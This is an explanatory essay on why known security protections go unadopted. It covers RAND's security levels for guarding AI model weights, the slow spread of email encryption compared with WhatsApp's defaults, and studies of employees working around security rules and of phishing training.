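# Why Known Security Practices Go Unadopted and What That Predicts for AI Developers

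## What protections are AI developers being asked to adopt?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, each hold a few very valuable files containing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies these files can run the model. Security specialists have worked out in some detail how a developer could stop criminals, foreign governments and its own staff from taking them. Whether developers will follow this advice is part of an older question about how security protections spread among people and organisations that could use them but often do not.

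A protection can be known, available and affordable and still go unused, as software updates show most plainly. When a supplier learns of a flaw in a program, it usually issues a correction, called a patch, that the customer only has to install. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists several cases of uninstalled patches. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws dating from 2010 to 2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. The breach of LastPass, a company that sells password security, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had existed for more than two years. In early 2024, automated scans were finding known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40 percent of websites.

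### Known, available, promised, in use

Adopting a protection involves four stages that are easy to confuse. A protection is known once specialists understand it and agree that it helps. It is available once an organisation can buy or build it without new research. It is promised once a policy, contract or public statement commits the organisation to using it. It is in use throughout once it covers every person and system that needs it.

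Only the last stage counts as adoption, because attackers go where protection is missing. If a rule covers 99 laptops out of 100, attackers can target the other one. The same applies to whole classes of defence. RAND points out that money spent on keeping out malicious software does not make up for a weak door lock or a bribed employee, and that a developer with otherwise thorough security can still lose its weights through a forgotten, less secure copy. This standard is too strict for some protections, such as software updates, which benefit a household that installs them whatever its neighbours do. It suits model weights because an attacker needs to copy them only once.

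AI developers already provide examples of the gaps between a protection being known, being available and being adopted. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while a chip works on it, and the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that developers should use it to protect model weights. But in mid-2024, the versions for AI chips were not ready for production. That year RAND named eight urgent priorities, including giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up programmes to detect malicious employees. It judged that developers could achieve most of them within about a year if they prioritised them, but that the leading developers had not yet fully implemented them.

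### What a thief gains

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of data and skilled staff. Training cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and newer models have since overtaken both. Someone who copies the weights skips all of this. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into. In 2024, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

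A stolen copy also escapes the developer's supervision. Developers can monitor what customers ask, block dangerous requests and close accounts, but they cannot do any of this once a model is running on somebody else's machines, and they cannot recall the weights. By RAND's count, a leading developer's weights had leaked once by 2024, or twice on a looser reading. The leaked models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

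Not every model is worth guarding. Some developers publish their weights, after which protecting any particular copy is pointless. RAND described what each level of security would require but took no position on which models need which level.

A developer's two main kinds of secret are its model weights and its algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study also from RAND, defines the latter as the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

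A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are a single model that will become outdated. A stolen insight is not a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to exploit it. One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen this method before its publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building models.

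Weights and insights also differ in how easily a developer can secure them. Weights are a very large file, and few people need to read the raw numbers, so a developer can keep them on a handful of servers and monitor what leaves those servers. Insights are in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some are short enough to pass on in conversation. The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about leaks through people, whether by bribery, recruitment, casual talk or conference presentations. The study's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few employees hold all of it, which conflicts with how researchers like to work. Because weights are easier to protect, a developer that cannot secure them is unlikely to secure its insights.

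### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 framework is still the most detailed account of what protecting weights would involve. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways someone might get at the weights. These fall into nine categories and include unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery, blackmail and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the great majority of them somewhere. RAND then defined five categories of attacker by the size of the operation each could mount, and set a security level for each.

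| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee who already has access |
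| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge |

The wording is weaker for SL5 than for the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system is one that a developer could plausibly claim can likely thwart its attackers.

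RAND had experts score each attack route from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker, to decide which defences belong at which security level. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding against an average technology company, and 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND generally introduces a defence at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. Paying or persuading an employee to help scores 1 for amateurs and lone professionals and 4 for crime syndicates, so serious insider controls begin at SL3. Placing a trained agent among the job applicants scores 1 even for syndicates, 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones. SL2 therefore leaves insiders out altogether, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

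SL2 consists mostly of ordinary security practices, applied thoroughly. Staff log in to sensitive systems with a hardware key, a small physical device with no code that a fraudster could talk them into reading out over the phone. Weights are kept on servers, never on laptops. Work devices get security updates within seven days, and an outside firm tests the defences.

Under SL3, nobody, however senior, can open the weights file directly; researchers work through software designed to make copying hard. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and making a full copy of the weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. No more than 20 people can make copies. The company runs background checks on every employee and every six months rescreens those with access to the weights.

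One option at SL3 is to cap the data that can leave the machines holding the weights. RAND gives the example of a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take some 285 years to leak out. Because a compressed or partial copy may be useful too, RAND advises treating the weights as a tenth of their real size or less. At a tenth, the theft would still take nearly three decades. Some of the experts thought such limits would be enormously useful and cause almost no disruption, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

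SL4 moves the limits from software into hardware, so the physical connections out of the protected area can carry at most a small fraction of the weights in a year. Phones and laptops stay outside that area. The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions. SL5 adds a network for training and research with no connection to the outside world, armed guards, a rule that nobody works on the system alone, and purpose-built devices that can run a model but cannot release its weights. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, partly because some of that equipment did not exist, and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

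The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They were also split on whether a developer must reduce access to a few dozen people or fewer. So a developer that omits hardware keys is ignoring settled advice, while one that declines some SL4 measure may have a reasonable argument. RAND said the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, although NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had talks on an SL3 standard and an SL5 specification on the agenda of a July workshop. Security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State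 Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

### What the controls cost

The table below sorts the main controls by what they require of the company installing them, because this predicts adoption better than which attackers they stop.

| Group | Main controls | Where they mostly appear | What they demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good practice | Hardware login keys; managed devices with prompt updates; weights kept off laptops; outside security tests | SL1 and SL2 | Some money and persistence; little change to daily work |
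| Controls that slow research | Two-party approval; isolated networks; limits on outgoing data; few people with access to the weights | SL3 and SL4, with full isolation at SL5 | Delay and inconvenience for researchers, every working day |
| Controls that need years of preparation | Special facilities; purpose-built hardware; staff vetted to government standards | SL4 and SL5 | Heavy spending before the need is certain, and probably government help |

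Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar gradient for insights. Their two lowest levels impose little burden, the third begins to noticeably constrain daily work, and the top two are likely to reshape how the organisation operates.

Many of the tools researchers use to debug models or study their inner workings need full access to the weights, and RAND notes that these tools, in their current form, violate the SL3 rules. A developer would have to rebuild them, move the work to an isolated room, or give it up. SL3 also requires a security review before sensitive actions, and SL4 requires a wait of at least a day before changing the code that guards the weights, so that more people can object.

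The groups overlap somewhat because some protections vary widely in scale. A company can order a basic background check this week, but it would take much more work to set up a vetting programme like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, which is RAND's model for vetting at SL4. An isolated network can be one locked room or an entire data centre.

The last group of protections takes much longer to put in place than the others. A company can hand out hardware keys soon after a security scare, but it cannot quickly produce a shielded building or a chip that nobody has designed. RAND estimated in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy, and doubted whether anyone would start without being pressed. A developer that waits until its models are clearly worth a major state's best effort to steal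 will have to rely on its existing security until the new measures are ready.

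## Why did end-to-end encryption stay marginal for decades?

Anyone with a computer has been able to encrypt their email since 1991, but hardly anyone does. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. With ordinary email, the sender's and recipient's providers can also read it and keep a copy. Web encryption (HTTPS) secures the connection between a browser and the provider, but the provider still sees the text.

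*27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later* (Stransky et al., 2022) examined 27 years of email at a large university, 81.6 million messages from 37,089 users. Only 5.46 percent of users had ever used S/MIME or PGP, the two main systems for securing email. Users encrypted 0.06 percent of the messages, about 49,000, and digitally signed 2.8 percent. A signature proves who sent a message but does not hide its contents. Other organisations may encrypt more, but even ten times this rate would be less than 1 percent of email.

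End-to-end encryption did become common in messaging apps. In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning it on for more than a billion people, who only had to update the app. Email encryption uses much the same mathematics, so something else must explain the difference in adoption.

### Public keys and the trouble of knowing whose they are

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key by some safe route. In 1976 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the private key, which the owner keeps secret, can decrypt it. The owner can also sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

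Alice still needs to know whose public key she has. If an attacker passes off a key as Bob's, she will encrypt her message to the attacker. S/MIME uses certificates, in which an authority vouches that a key belongs to an address. S/MIME grew out of an earlier effort called PEM, according to the survey *SoK: Securing Email* (2018). PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) has no central authority, so its users vouch for one another's keys. Phil Zimmermann, an American peace activist, released it in 1991. According to OpenNews, he wanted grassroots political groups to be able to work without worrying about government eavesdropping.

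### What a PGP user had to do

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface, with buttons, icons and pull-down menus, was good by the standards of ordinary software. Their 12 participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, but none could explain beforehand how public-key cryptography differs from secret-key cryptography. Each played a political campaign volunteer and had 90 minutes, with the manuals available, to send the candidate's itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. A researcher played the colleagues, answering emails and giving hints when a message arrived unencrypted or encrypted with the wrong key.

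Four of the 12 participants sent a correctly encrypted message to the whole team. The table lists what went wrong at each step of the task.

| Step | What it involved | How the participants fared |
|---|---|---|
| Make a key pair | Generate a public and a private key, and choose a pass phrase to guard the private one | One made key pairs for his colleagues instead of himself; another forgot her pass phrase and had to make new keys |
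| Publish the public key | Send it to a key server (a public online directory) or email it to colleagues | Ten managed it, three of them only after a reminder; some feared they would publish the private key by accident |
| Collect the recipients' keys | Look each person up on the key server | Eight managed it, five of them with some prompting |
| Check those keys | Decide whether each one really belongs to the person named | Three of the eight expressed any concern, and none used the program's own ratings |
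| Encrypt | Select the recipients' public keys | Seven used only their own public key; one never found out how to encrypt |
| Decrypt a reply | Use the private key and pass phrase | Five received a reply; one failed after 25 minutes and another at first mistook the message for a key |
| Prepare for loss | Back up the keys, and store a notice that can cancel them later | Of three people asked to make the notice, one cancelled a test key, one cancelled her real key and one ignored the request |

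The most common mistake was encrypting the message with one's own key. This was reasonable, because PGP's icons showed keys and padlocks, and an ordinary key both locks and unlocks. A newcomer couldn't tell from the icons that the message should be encrypted with the recipient's key. The most dangerous mistake was sending the itinerary unencrypted, which three people did while exploring the program. Two noticed immediately, but the third seemed to think that PGP had encrypted the message automatically.

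Users could not undo some errors. Anyone who lost their private key and had no backup could no longer read any message encrypted for that key. A key that a user sent to the server while experimenting stayed there permanently.

Sixteen years later, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail such as Gmail. They recruited 20 students in pairs of friends, put the friends in separate rooms and gave one of them tax details to send to the other. This was more realistic than the 1999 test, in which the "colleagues" were dummy accounts whose keys were already on the server. The recipient was now a second beginner, who had to install the program and make keys before anyone could send them anything encrypted.

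Only one of the ten pairs succeeded. They needed the full 45 minutes, and were the only pair in which someone had already learned about public-key cryptography. In two pairs the sender never worked out how to send an encrypted message, and in two more the recipient did not realise that reading it required Mailvelope. Seven pairs encrypted with the sender's own key, as seven individuals had in 1999. One participant got around the problem by emailing his friend his private key and its password. Another said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." The sample was small and young and had less time than Whitten and Tygar's, so the lower success rate does not mean that PGP had become harder to use, but the results do show that it was still difficult.

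Developers had meanwhile tried to hide the details of encryption from users. In 2005 Simson Garfinkel and Robert Miller tested automatic key management with 43 people, using S/MIME in the mail program Outlook Express. Akgul, Abu-Salma and colleagues, in *Secrecy, Flagging, and Paranoia Revisited*, credit them with showing that automation and a better interface could improve results. But with automation, users could not always tell what the software had done. In a pilot study of PGP 9, *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt* (2006), Sheng, Broderick and colleagues found that encryption had become so unobtrusive that people were unsure whether a message they received had been encrypted. When only some messages are secret, users need to know which ones, and hiding the controls makes that harder.

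### People who could encrypt and mostly didn't

All these experiments measured whether people could encrypt something when asked. Whitten and Tygar themselves pointed out that people at home sit down to send email, not to manage security. If difficulty were the only reason people didn't encrypt, those who had already overcome it should have encrypted often.

The university data include such a group. Some S/MIME users had already exchanged certificates with each other, the step at which most of the laboratory participants failed. On average, they encrypted 3.36 percent of the emails between them. Part of the reason is still technical. Stransky and colleagues found that people who used several mail programs encrypted less, and they attribute some of the shortfall to key management. Even so, it is hard to explain the rest by confusion alone.

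Activists are a stronger test because they have something to hide. *The Motivated Can Encrypt (Even with PGP)* (2021) followed up people who had attended PGP training through a non-profit that supports social movements. More than half were still using PGP 6 to 40 months later, although easier encrypted apps such as Signal had spread in the meantime. So ordinary people can keep using PGP if they have training and a reason to use it. But those whose activism was riskier were less likely to be long-term users. They may have sensibly moved to Signal, but the finding does not fit the idea that people adopt protection in proportion to their danger.

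*Secrecy, flagging, and paranoia* (Gaw, Felten and Fernandez-Kelly, 2006) reports interviews with staff at a protest organisation about when they encrypted their email and when they did not. Gaw's doctoral thesis, *Ideals and Reality* (2009), gives the interviews at length. The group needed secrecy because it planned direct actions that could lead to arrests. Infiltrators had got into it before, and it had lost laptops to confiscation. It also had technical staff who would set up PGP for anyone who needed it. These conditions made the group a good candidate for adopting encryption routinely.

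Staff encrypted donors' card numbers and plans for protests, but thought that encrypting anything else was excessive. A researcher who shredded his papers and encrypted part of his hard drive still sent public information in plain text. A woman who had used PGP for two actions did not remember it as hard, but could not see why "normal people" would encrypt a note to their mother. Another employee said she was not paranoid enough to think the CIA was reading her email.

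People also took encryption as a sign that a message was important. A fundraiser, whom Gaw calls Abe, complained that a colleague encrypted everything, including requests for a meeting at two o'clock, so Abe had to enter his pass phrase to read trivial messages. OpenNews reports that some journalists were similarly annoyed to receive encrypted mail from a stranger.

There is a good security argument for encrypting trivial messages too. If people encrypt only their secrets, an eavesdropper who cannot read the messages can still see who is exchanging secrets and when, and a burst of encrypted mail to one city suggests that something is about to happen there. The technical staff knew this argument, but none of the other employees raised it. Those employees were willing to protect their own secrets and would have followed a policy if the organisation had set one, but they had less reason to do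 the extra work of encrypting dull messages to hide a colleague's important ones.

Gaw interviewed nine people in one organisation and did not measure how much they encrypted, so the study does not show how common these attitudes were. It also does not rule out usability as a cause. Abe estimated that encrypting every message by hand would add an hour to his day, and said he would encrypt everything if it were easier. His colleague's habit irritated him because of the typing it required. An encrypted message seemed pretentious because it took both people effort, so the social reasons depended partly on usability.

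Messaging apps removed most of this effort, but other obstacles remained. *Obstacles to the Adoption of Secure Communication Tools* (Abu-Salma, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 60 people about the tools they used and why. People wanted to reach their contacts, and this goal "overrides everything else, including security", as Help Net Security quotes the researchers. A secure app with few users was of little use to them, and an app cannot usually exchange messages with its rivals. This was a bigger obstacle than usability.

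Most users also could not judge how secure the apps were. Abu-Salma and colleagues found that the vast majority did not understand what end-to-end encryption is. Users misunderstood four of the seven criteria on a scorecard that a digital rights group had published to help people choose an app. The other three criteria reward open-source code, documentation and independent audits, but users saw these as weaknesses because they believed that security depends on keeping the design secret. Boing Boing (2017) reprinted these findings under the heading *Why don't people use secure internet tools?* An app maker that spent money on better encryption could therefore expect few customers to notice, and some to conclude that the app was less secure.

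### Email providers and governments

Email companies could have handled encryption for their users, but they had reasons to keep mail readable. Until 2017, Google scanned Gmail messages to choose advertisements. Spam filters and mailbox search also work more easily on text the provider can read. Customer support is easier too, because a provider that cannot read the mail cannot restore it for a customer who has lost the key. Providers also could not switch on encryption alone, because email passes between companies and the recipient's company would have to take part.

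Governments worked against strong encryption more directly. In the early 1990s the United States restricted its export under the same rules as weapons, and after PGP spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government kept a copy of the keys. The industry largely rejected the chip. The United States loosened its export rules in 2000.

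This opposition probably delayed encryption in mass-market products during the 1990s, but it explains much less of what came afterwards. By 2005 people could use S/MIME in Outlook Express, a mail program that came with Windows, and almost nobody did. Providers' commercial interests fit the later period better, although these differed between companies. Apple made its money from devices, and WhatsApp carried no advertising in 2016, so neither gave up much income by encrypting messages it could otherwise have read.

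### What WhatsApp changed

Apple built end-to-end encryption into iMessage in 2011. WhatsApp later did the same on a larger scale and across different makes of phone. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, began making it the default in Facebook Messenger in December 2023.

WhatsApp made encryption the default and gave users no way to turn it off. Users did not have to judge whether a message was secret enough to encrypt, and they could not send a secret in plain text by forgetting to press a button. They also no longer had to work out which messages the software had encrypted, a problem that had troubled users of PGP 9.

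WhatsApp also took over the key handling. When someone installs the app, their phone generates the keys and sends the public one to WhatsApp's directory. When a friend writes to them, the friend's app fetches that key, encrypts the message and sends it, and the recipient's app decrypts it. The user sees none of these steps, which are the ones in the table above that most of Whitten and Tygar's participants could not complete.

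Finally, a PGP user had to persuade each correspondent to install the program and make keys. One employee at the protest organisation started using PGP only because a colleague refused to send him some information until he had a key. WhatsApp's users already had their friends and relatives on the app, and the encrypted version reached them as an ordinary update.

Users had to trust the company somewhat more, because whoever runs the key directory could hand out a false key and read the messages encrypted with it. Users can guard against this by comparing codes on their two phones, but according to the research that Akgul and colleagues review, people find this slow and difficult and may not understand its purpose. PGP asked its users to check every key, and most of Whitten and Tygar's participants who got that far did not. Even though its operator might cheat, a directory that covers a billion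 people protects far more messages than a stricter system they never start using.

Defaults also seem to have weakened the stigma. Gaw and colleagues predicted in 2006 that automatic encryption would do so, and Akgul and colleagues tested the idea some 14 years later. They showed 357 Americans an app-store page for an invented messaging app, varying how it described the security, how prominently, and whether encryption was always on or had to be switched on. Participants thought the app suitable for everyday conversation even when it encrypted everything. Some stigma remained, as calling the encryption "military-grade" made people more likely to think its users were paranoid. The study measured opinions about a fictional app, not behaviour, but opinions had kept Gaw's activists from encrypting routinely.

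Users' understanding of encryption did not improve as its use spread. Akgul and colleagues note that people who already have an encrypted app often use email or text messages to send something confidential, because they do not know what protection the app offers or do not believe in it. WhatsApp's encryption spread without its users wanting it or knowing what it was, so public education about encryption was evidently not a precondition for adoption, though it might have been worthwhile for other reasons.

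The protections RAND recommends to AI developers differ in the same way. A server that caps outgoing data works whether or not researchers think about it, while two-party approval takes a little of two people's time each time, as PGP did.

End-to-end encryption has spread little where nobody introduced it centrally. The blog post *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* observes that much workplace writing has shifted from email to Slack and Teams, which encrypt the connection to the server but leave the text readable there. It predicts that PGP and S/MIME will be used even less than before.

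### Companies that took encryption away again

A company that can turn on encryption for all its users can also withdraw it. In 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what people store in iCloud, including phone backups. In February 2025 it stopped offering the feature to new users in the United Kingdom, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. iMessage stayed end-to-end encrypted there, but a backup can contain copies of the same messages, and without Advanced Data Protection Apple holds the keys to the backup.

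No known government order made Instagram drop end-to-end encryption. Its owner, Meta, had argued for years that extending the encryption across Messenger and Instagram was technically hard, as Lovejoy (2026) recalls in *Instagram encryption U-turn leaves us all more vulnerable*. Instagram eventually offered it, but only as an option. When Meta announced that the option would end on 8 May 2026, Wicho (2026) pointed out in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* that it was off by default and unavailable in many places. Meta said it was ending the option because very few people used it. Agenciafe (2026) reported that it was gone by June.

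The history of PGP made low use predictable, since people had to find, understand and turn on the setting. Meta took low use as evidence that users did not want encryption, but Messenger's users had not asked for it in large numbers either, and they got it because Meta changed the default. In November 2026 the company launched Direct, a separate messaging app from Instagram, and GadgetBond's *Meta's new Direct app raises fresh privacy questions* (2026) cited the Instagram decision as one reason for concern about the app.

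Apple and Meta both withdrew optional features. Removing an option affects only the people who had found and chosen it, who are usually a minority. Removing encryption from WhatsApp would affect every user at once and be much harder to do quietly, though the company could do it with an update, just as it introduced the encryption.

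## Why do employees work around security controls?

Employees are less free than people at home to ignore security tools, because their employer sets the rules, installs the software and can discipline anyone who disobeys. They still break security rules, and researchers who asked them why found that many were just trying to get their work done.

### Rules that made passwords weaker

By the late 1990s the telephone company BT was spending more and more on resetting forgotten passwords, according to the lecture slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. This led to Adams and Sasse's study *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). They collected 139 questionnaires, about half from one technology company, and interviewed 30 people there and at a construction firm. Half the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

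Security departments attributed this to carelessness, but the employees blamed the rules. They needed different passwords for different systems and had to keep changing them. One man had to change his every month. Some numbered their passwords (name1, name2, name3), but similar passwords are easy to confuse, so people wrote those down too. The frequent changes, which are supposed to limit the damage from a stolen password, made passwords easier to steal here.

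Security staff who found the notes concluded that users were hopeless and brought in stricter rules. These took more effort to follow, so employees wrote more notes. Security staff also told employees little about the threats, for fear of helping attackers, so employees had to guess. One manager had never seen any hacking and so did not think it was a problem. Most employees took care when they could see a reason to. At the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, employees looked after their own passwords very well.

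Employees also shared passwords when individual ones didn't suit the way their team worked. One cheerfully admitted using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong. Logging, one of the main controls against insider misuse, depends on each account belonging to one person. When someone borrows a password, the log identifies the wrong person.

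### The compliance budget and shadow security

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended largely on how much of a burden compliance was to them personally and what they expected to get out of it. The researchers concluded that people put up with a certain amount of security effort and then start to cut corners. They called this limited tolerance the compliance budget.

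If this account is right, the effect of a new rule depends on how many rules there are already. Employees may accept a ten-second check at one company but evade the same check at another, where passwords and forms have already used up their patience. An employer should therefore drop rules that achieve little, to leave room for those that matter. But seventeen interviews cannot show how much effort any employee will tolerate, so a company may find out that it has asked too much only when people stop complying.

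Employees who stop following a security policy may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. All of them knew that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But when the official method was too slow or did not work, employees made up their own, which the researchers called shadow security. One employee without an encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards, knowing that this was imperfect but quicker than following the policy.

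Employees often worked around security controls because of delays. Forty-seven people said that following the rules slowed their work, and 38 had made their own arrangements because IT support took too long. Thirteen described employees using colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. In one case, a new team member borrowed logins for about four months and got his own access when he was about to leave. Fifty-three people said security had stopped them from doing a task altogether, and 43 had found unapproved workarounds.

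Managers often went along with this. They decided who in their teams could see what, but they cared more about output than security, and none of the three managers in the study had received security training. The interviewees were volunteers who answered a company newsletter, so the counts do not show how common each workaround was. Telling these employees that security matters would probably have achieved little, since they already believed it.

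### Herley's case for ignoring advice

Herley, a Microsoft researcher, went further in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), arguing that people who ignore security advice are often right to do so. He pointed out that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

Suppose an attack hits 1 percent of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or just under one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. In general, if advice reduces a user's yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm costs H, it is worth following only when

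cost of following the advice < Δp × H.

Herley applied this to phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or typing their password into a fake website. Common advice was to read web addresses carefully. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37 percent of users a year. If each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. For 180 million American adults online, with their time valued at twice the minimum wage, the checking would cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for victims' clearing-up time. Phishers also stole an estimated $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, which banks usually refunded.

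These figures are old, and Herley complained that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed. The inequality is still a useful test of any rule, provided that H includes everyone's losses, because users deciding whether to follow a rule count only their own. If criminals take over a home computer and use it to attack strangers, the strangers bear losses from a decision they didn't make, which economists call an externality.

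At work the gap is usually wider. Security controls take up employees' time and make them miss deadlines, while most of the harm from a breach falls on the employer and its customers. Evading a control can therefore make sense for an employee even when the company has strong reason to keep it.

### What phishing training achieves

Many organisations respond to careless behaviour with training, often by sending employees fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks. This is one of the few attempts to change employees' security behaviour that researchers have tested in large trials.

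*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups, and each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups received different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error page. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. After adjusting for differences between the emails and other factors, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5 percent.

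The wording of the email mattered far more than training. A fake password notice got under 2 percent of recipients to click, while one about vacation policy got 31 percent, and trained and untrained staff clicked at almost the same rate. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. The hospital system also required general security training every year, but people who had just taken it did no better than those who were overdue.

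Over half the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail later tests than those who did not, but they may already have been more careful.

An earlier trial found that training made employees more susceptible to phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes how a large company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for one, but they didn't have to read it. This half went on to perform 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half.

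*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) offers one possible reason. Some of the 25 employees interviewed in a follow-up at a Swiss company had mistaken the tests for real attacks and thought the training page meant that the IT department had protected them. In the accompanying experiment, which sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees, training and a simple reminder both helped. Among people who failed at least one test, 10 of the 127 who received no response failed all three, compared with 1 of the 151 who saw the training page and 2 of the 136 who got an email saying that another failure would mean compulsory training. These numbers are small, but they suggest that training helped mainly by reminding people of the threat, and that the lesson itself added little. Offering chocolates for reporting suspicious emails made no measurable difference.

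*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that regular phishing tests with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months. It also reports that its design did not rule out every other explanation. For example, about a quarter of employees were on leave in any given summer week, and people on holiday click on fewer emails. Since some fake emails are much more convincing than others, a falling click rate is hard to interpret without an untrained group that receives the same emails.

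*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), the newest analysis, covers 19,341 university employees and 17 rounds of fake emails sent between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one round clicked in the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing a lesson still seemed to raise the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase. Because everyone who clicked saw a lesson, the study could not measure the effect of clicking alone.

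The controlled trials suggest that ordinary phishing training does little and badly designed training can backfire. Other measures did better in the 2021 trial. Warnings on suspicious emails cut dangerous actions by about two thirds, and a button for reporting such emails let the company spot a new attack within minutes. Ho and colleagues recommend spending on technical protections, such as hardware login keys, rather than on training.

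Training is even less promising against deliberate workarounds than against phishing. Phishing victims fail to notice something, and training might at least make them more alert, but someone who borrows a colleague's login while waiting for access usually knows the rule already.

### What an approval costs

Two-party approval, which is used in intelligence and nuclear work, strains a compliance budget. A hypothetical AI developer might have 200 researchers who each need approval five times a day to work with model weights. If each approval takes four minutes of staff time, including the researcher's wait and the colleague's check, approvals would take about 67 staff-hours a day. That is the working time of about eight full-time employees, and each researcher would lose up to 20 minutes a day.

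The total depends heavily on how the developer arranges the approvals:

| Arrangement | Minutes a day | Staff-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 researchers, five approvals each, four minutes per approval | 4,000 | 67 |
| The same, but each approval takes one minute | 1,000 | 17 |
| One four-minute approval covers a researcher's whole day | 800 | 13 |
| Only 40 people have access, with five four-minute approvals each | 800 | 13 |
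| Only 40 people have access, and each approval takes one minute | 200 | 3 |

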